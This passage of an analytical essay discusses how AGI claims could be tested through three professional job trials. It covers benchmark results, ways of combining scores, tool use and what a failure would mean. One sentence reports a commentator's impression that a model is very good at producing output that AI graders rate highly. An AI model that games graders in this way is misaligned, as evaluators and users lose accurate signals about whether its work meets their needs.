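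Brand and Burnham (2026) argue the opposite in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, which reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. In all three, the agent works from one fixed request, without talking to the client or having to consider wider company policy or strategy. They therefore conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over a digital profession. They expect such scores to mean that professionals do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

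The scores they collected in February 2026 support their caution. GPT-5.2 Pro's work beat the professional's in 60% of GDPval comparisons and tied in 14%. Counting a tie as half a win gives 67%, well above the 50% expected from an equally good professional. Yet in the same month, the best model on the Remote Labor Index completed only 4% of the projects. The two tests require different skills, and the freelance projects often called for design software that the agents didn't have. Even so, a claim of AGI based on GDPval would have been hard to reconcile with the 4% result.

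In One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, Mollick writes that his job as a professor includes teaching, doing research, supporting students and filling out annual reports, so an AI that takes over one of these tasks changes the job without replacing it. Ho gives an example from Epoch AI's podcast. If an AI learned to write better questions than the staff, the hard part would become understanding those questions and asking good follow-ups during the recording. He argues that people often discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them, so a list of tasks written in advance will tend to make a job look easier to automate than it is.

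Both camps could accept nearly all of these results. They disagree about whether to call a system AGI if it can attempt almost anything but often needs someone to notice its mistakes. If the definition requires expert performance, Epoch AI's results are strong evidence that current models don't meet it. A pass in the three trials would be much harder to dismiss, because the agent can ask questions and revise its work, and in the software trial it has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

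### What a pass would leave open

Only the software trial lasts long enough to test whether an agent learns over several months. EdgeBench, which the Chinese technology company ByteDance introduced in July 2026, measures learning more directly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, it uses tasks on which older and newer models do about equally well at the first attempt, then measures how quickly each improves. Without the equal start, a model that began with more skill could look like a faster learner. ByteDance found that learning speed was doubling every three months.

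Learning a job requires remembering facts about it as well as getting better with practice. An engineer who hears in March that the tax report and the invoices share a rounding function should still remember it in June, while working on something else. The organizers of the software trial could test this by counting how many review comments repeat an earlier one. If 30% of the comments on the agent's changes in the third month were repeats, compared with 10% for the newly hired engineers, the agent would be learning less than they were, even if the maintainers accepted its work just as often.

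Current models also misjudge what people want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user meant. He adds that it seems very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but Mollick had similar trouble when he asked a different model for a fun course.

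The three trials would show some of this, but they contain little conflict. At work, two clients can want incompatible changes, and sometimes an employee has to talk a manager out of a bad idea. The organizers could add a few such cases. For example, a head teacher might ask for a shorter fractions video without the scene about the misconception, and a good creator would explain why that scene matters most.

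Passing all three jobs would also be weak evidence that the agent could do other jobs. The three were not chosen at random, and one reason for choosing them was that the same system could attempt them all at a computer. Even if they had been a random sample of all remote jobs, the share of remote jobs that the agent could do might still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. With random samples, showing that it can do more than half of remote jobs would take five passes out of five, and showing that it can do more than 90% would take 29 out of 29.

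The three jobs may also be too similar to test general ability. People check the three kinds of work in different ways, but an agent can produce all of them largely by writing code, including programs that run simulations or generate animated lessons. Very strong coding skill could therefore account for much of an agent's success in all three jobs.

The scores that Hindustan Times reports for three developers' models give a small hint of this:

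| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 53.9% |

The three models rank in the same order on coding and science, but Google's model moves from last to first on business workflows. With only three models, two unrelated benchmarks would rank them the same way about one time in six. Still, if the pattern holds for more models, a test designer would learn more by adding a different kind of job than by adding another technical one. Good candidates would be live tutoring, negotiating with suppliers, and managing a remote team, which all happen at a computer but involve little coding.

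### How to combine the results

The table compares four ways of combining the scores of a hypothetical agent that gets 0.9 in software engineering, 0.8 in computational science and 0.3 in educational content. Each score is the share of the agent's work that meets the professional standard. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together.

| Rule | Result | If software rises to 1.0 | If educational content rises to 0.4 |
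| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Jobs at 0.8 or above | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The average hides the failure in educational content. It also rewards a developer as much for perfecting the agent's best job as for improving its worst, and the best job may be easier to improve. The geometric mean rewards improvement in the weakest job more, but it can still be fairly high when one score is poor.

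An agent's lowest score across the three jobs is the most informative single number for a claim about generality, but it is a bad guide to usefulness. An agent that scores 0.67 in all three jobs has a much higher lowest score than the agent in the table, yet it would fail every job if the pass mark were 0.8. An employer who needs an engineer would be better off with the agent in the table.

Measurement error also tends to lower the minimum score. If an agent's true score is 0.8 in every job and each measurement has a standard error of 0.04, the lowest of the three measured scores will average about 0.77.

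More basically, the three trials don't use the same scale. Maintainers accept or reject code and specialists accept or reject reports, but learners take a test that measures the difference in how well two sets of lessons teach. Even equal acceptance rates for code and reports can mean different things, because the human baselines may differ.

It would be better to decide whether the agent passes each job separately, by comparing it with professionals who did the same work, and to require a pass in all three. The organizers should publish the three results with the verdict, so that someone who thinks one failure shouldn't rule out AGI can apply a different rule to the same evidence.

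### Must one system do all three?

If a different system passes each job, the results show that AI can do all three jobs but not that any one system is general. It is harder to decide how much a developer may change between jobs. Human employees also get different tools and training for each job, so the agent should be allowed to use the company's software and read the handbook a new employee would get. A developer who writes a program to divide every lesson into a plan, a storyboard and an animation goes beyond providing tools and training, because the developer has made some of the content creator's decisions in advance.

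The organizers could require the developer to submit the model, its memory system and its general tools before announcing the jobs. After that, the agent could write any further tools itself. Running many copies should be fine as long as the agent organizes them. In an experiment Anthropic describes, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system.

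It is less clear how to treat an agent that relies on other companies' models. Brand and Burnham note that one scaffold in the Remote Labor Index used Google's Veo 3 Preview to make videos, so the videos had Veo's trouble with readable text whichever model was being tested. An agent's score in educational content might therefore reflect the quality of its video tool. The organizers should record each outside model and run part of the trial without it.

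Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse, and organizations must apply for access to Mythos. If Fable passed the software trial and Mythos passed the science trial, that would be reasonable evidence that the model they share has both abilities, but it wouldn't show that a customer could get both in one product.

### Would failure disprove AGI?

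Very few people could pass all three trials. If one adult in a hundred could do each job professionally, and the abilities were unrelated, only one in a million could do all three. The abilities are related, so the real proportion is higher, but most engineers who excel at their own job would still fail at making lessons for nine-year-olds. It therefore seems odd to deny that a machine is generally intelligent because it can't do all three jobs.

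How strong this objection is depends on the definition of AGI. Mollick compares the AI with different experts for different tasks, so it doesn't matter that no single person could match them all. OpenAI's charter also sets a standard that no individual human meets, since nobody outperforms other people at most economically valuable work. Mollick's definition requires success only at "most" tasks, so failing one of the three jobs wouldn't refute a claim of AGI in his sense, but it would be a reason to test more jobs.

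If AGI only has to match the general ability of an ordinary person, the objection is much stronger. An engineer who can't teach fractions is still generally intelligent, because the engineer could probably learn to teach them with enough training. If an agent fails a trial, the fair response is therefore to let it learn, for example by giving it the training materials, feedback and practice that a person would get when changing careers, and then to repeat the trial with new assignments.

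An agent that passes the second time has shown something close to what Nilsson asked for, a system that people can teach to do a new job. If it fails again, the organizers should first rule out a missing tool, a safeguard or a fault in the scaffold as the cause. If none of these explains the failure, and most educated adults could learn the job, the failure would be good evidence against generality. If only a small minority of adults could learn the job, the failure would show that the agent is not an expert, but it might still be as general as a person.
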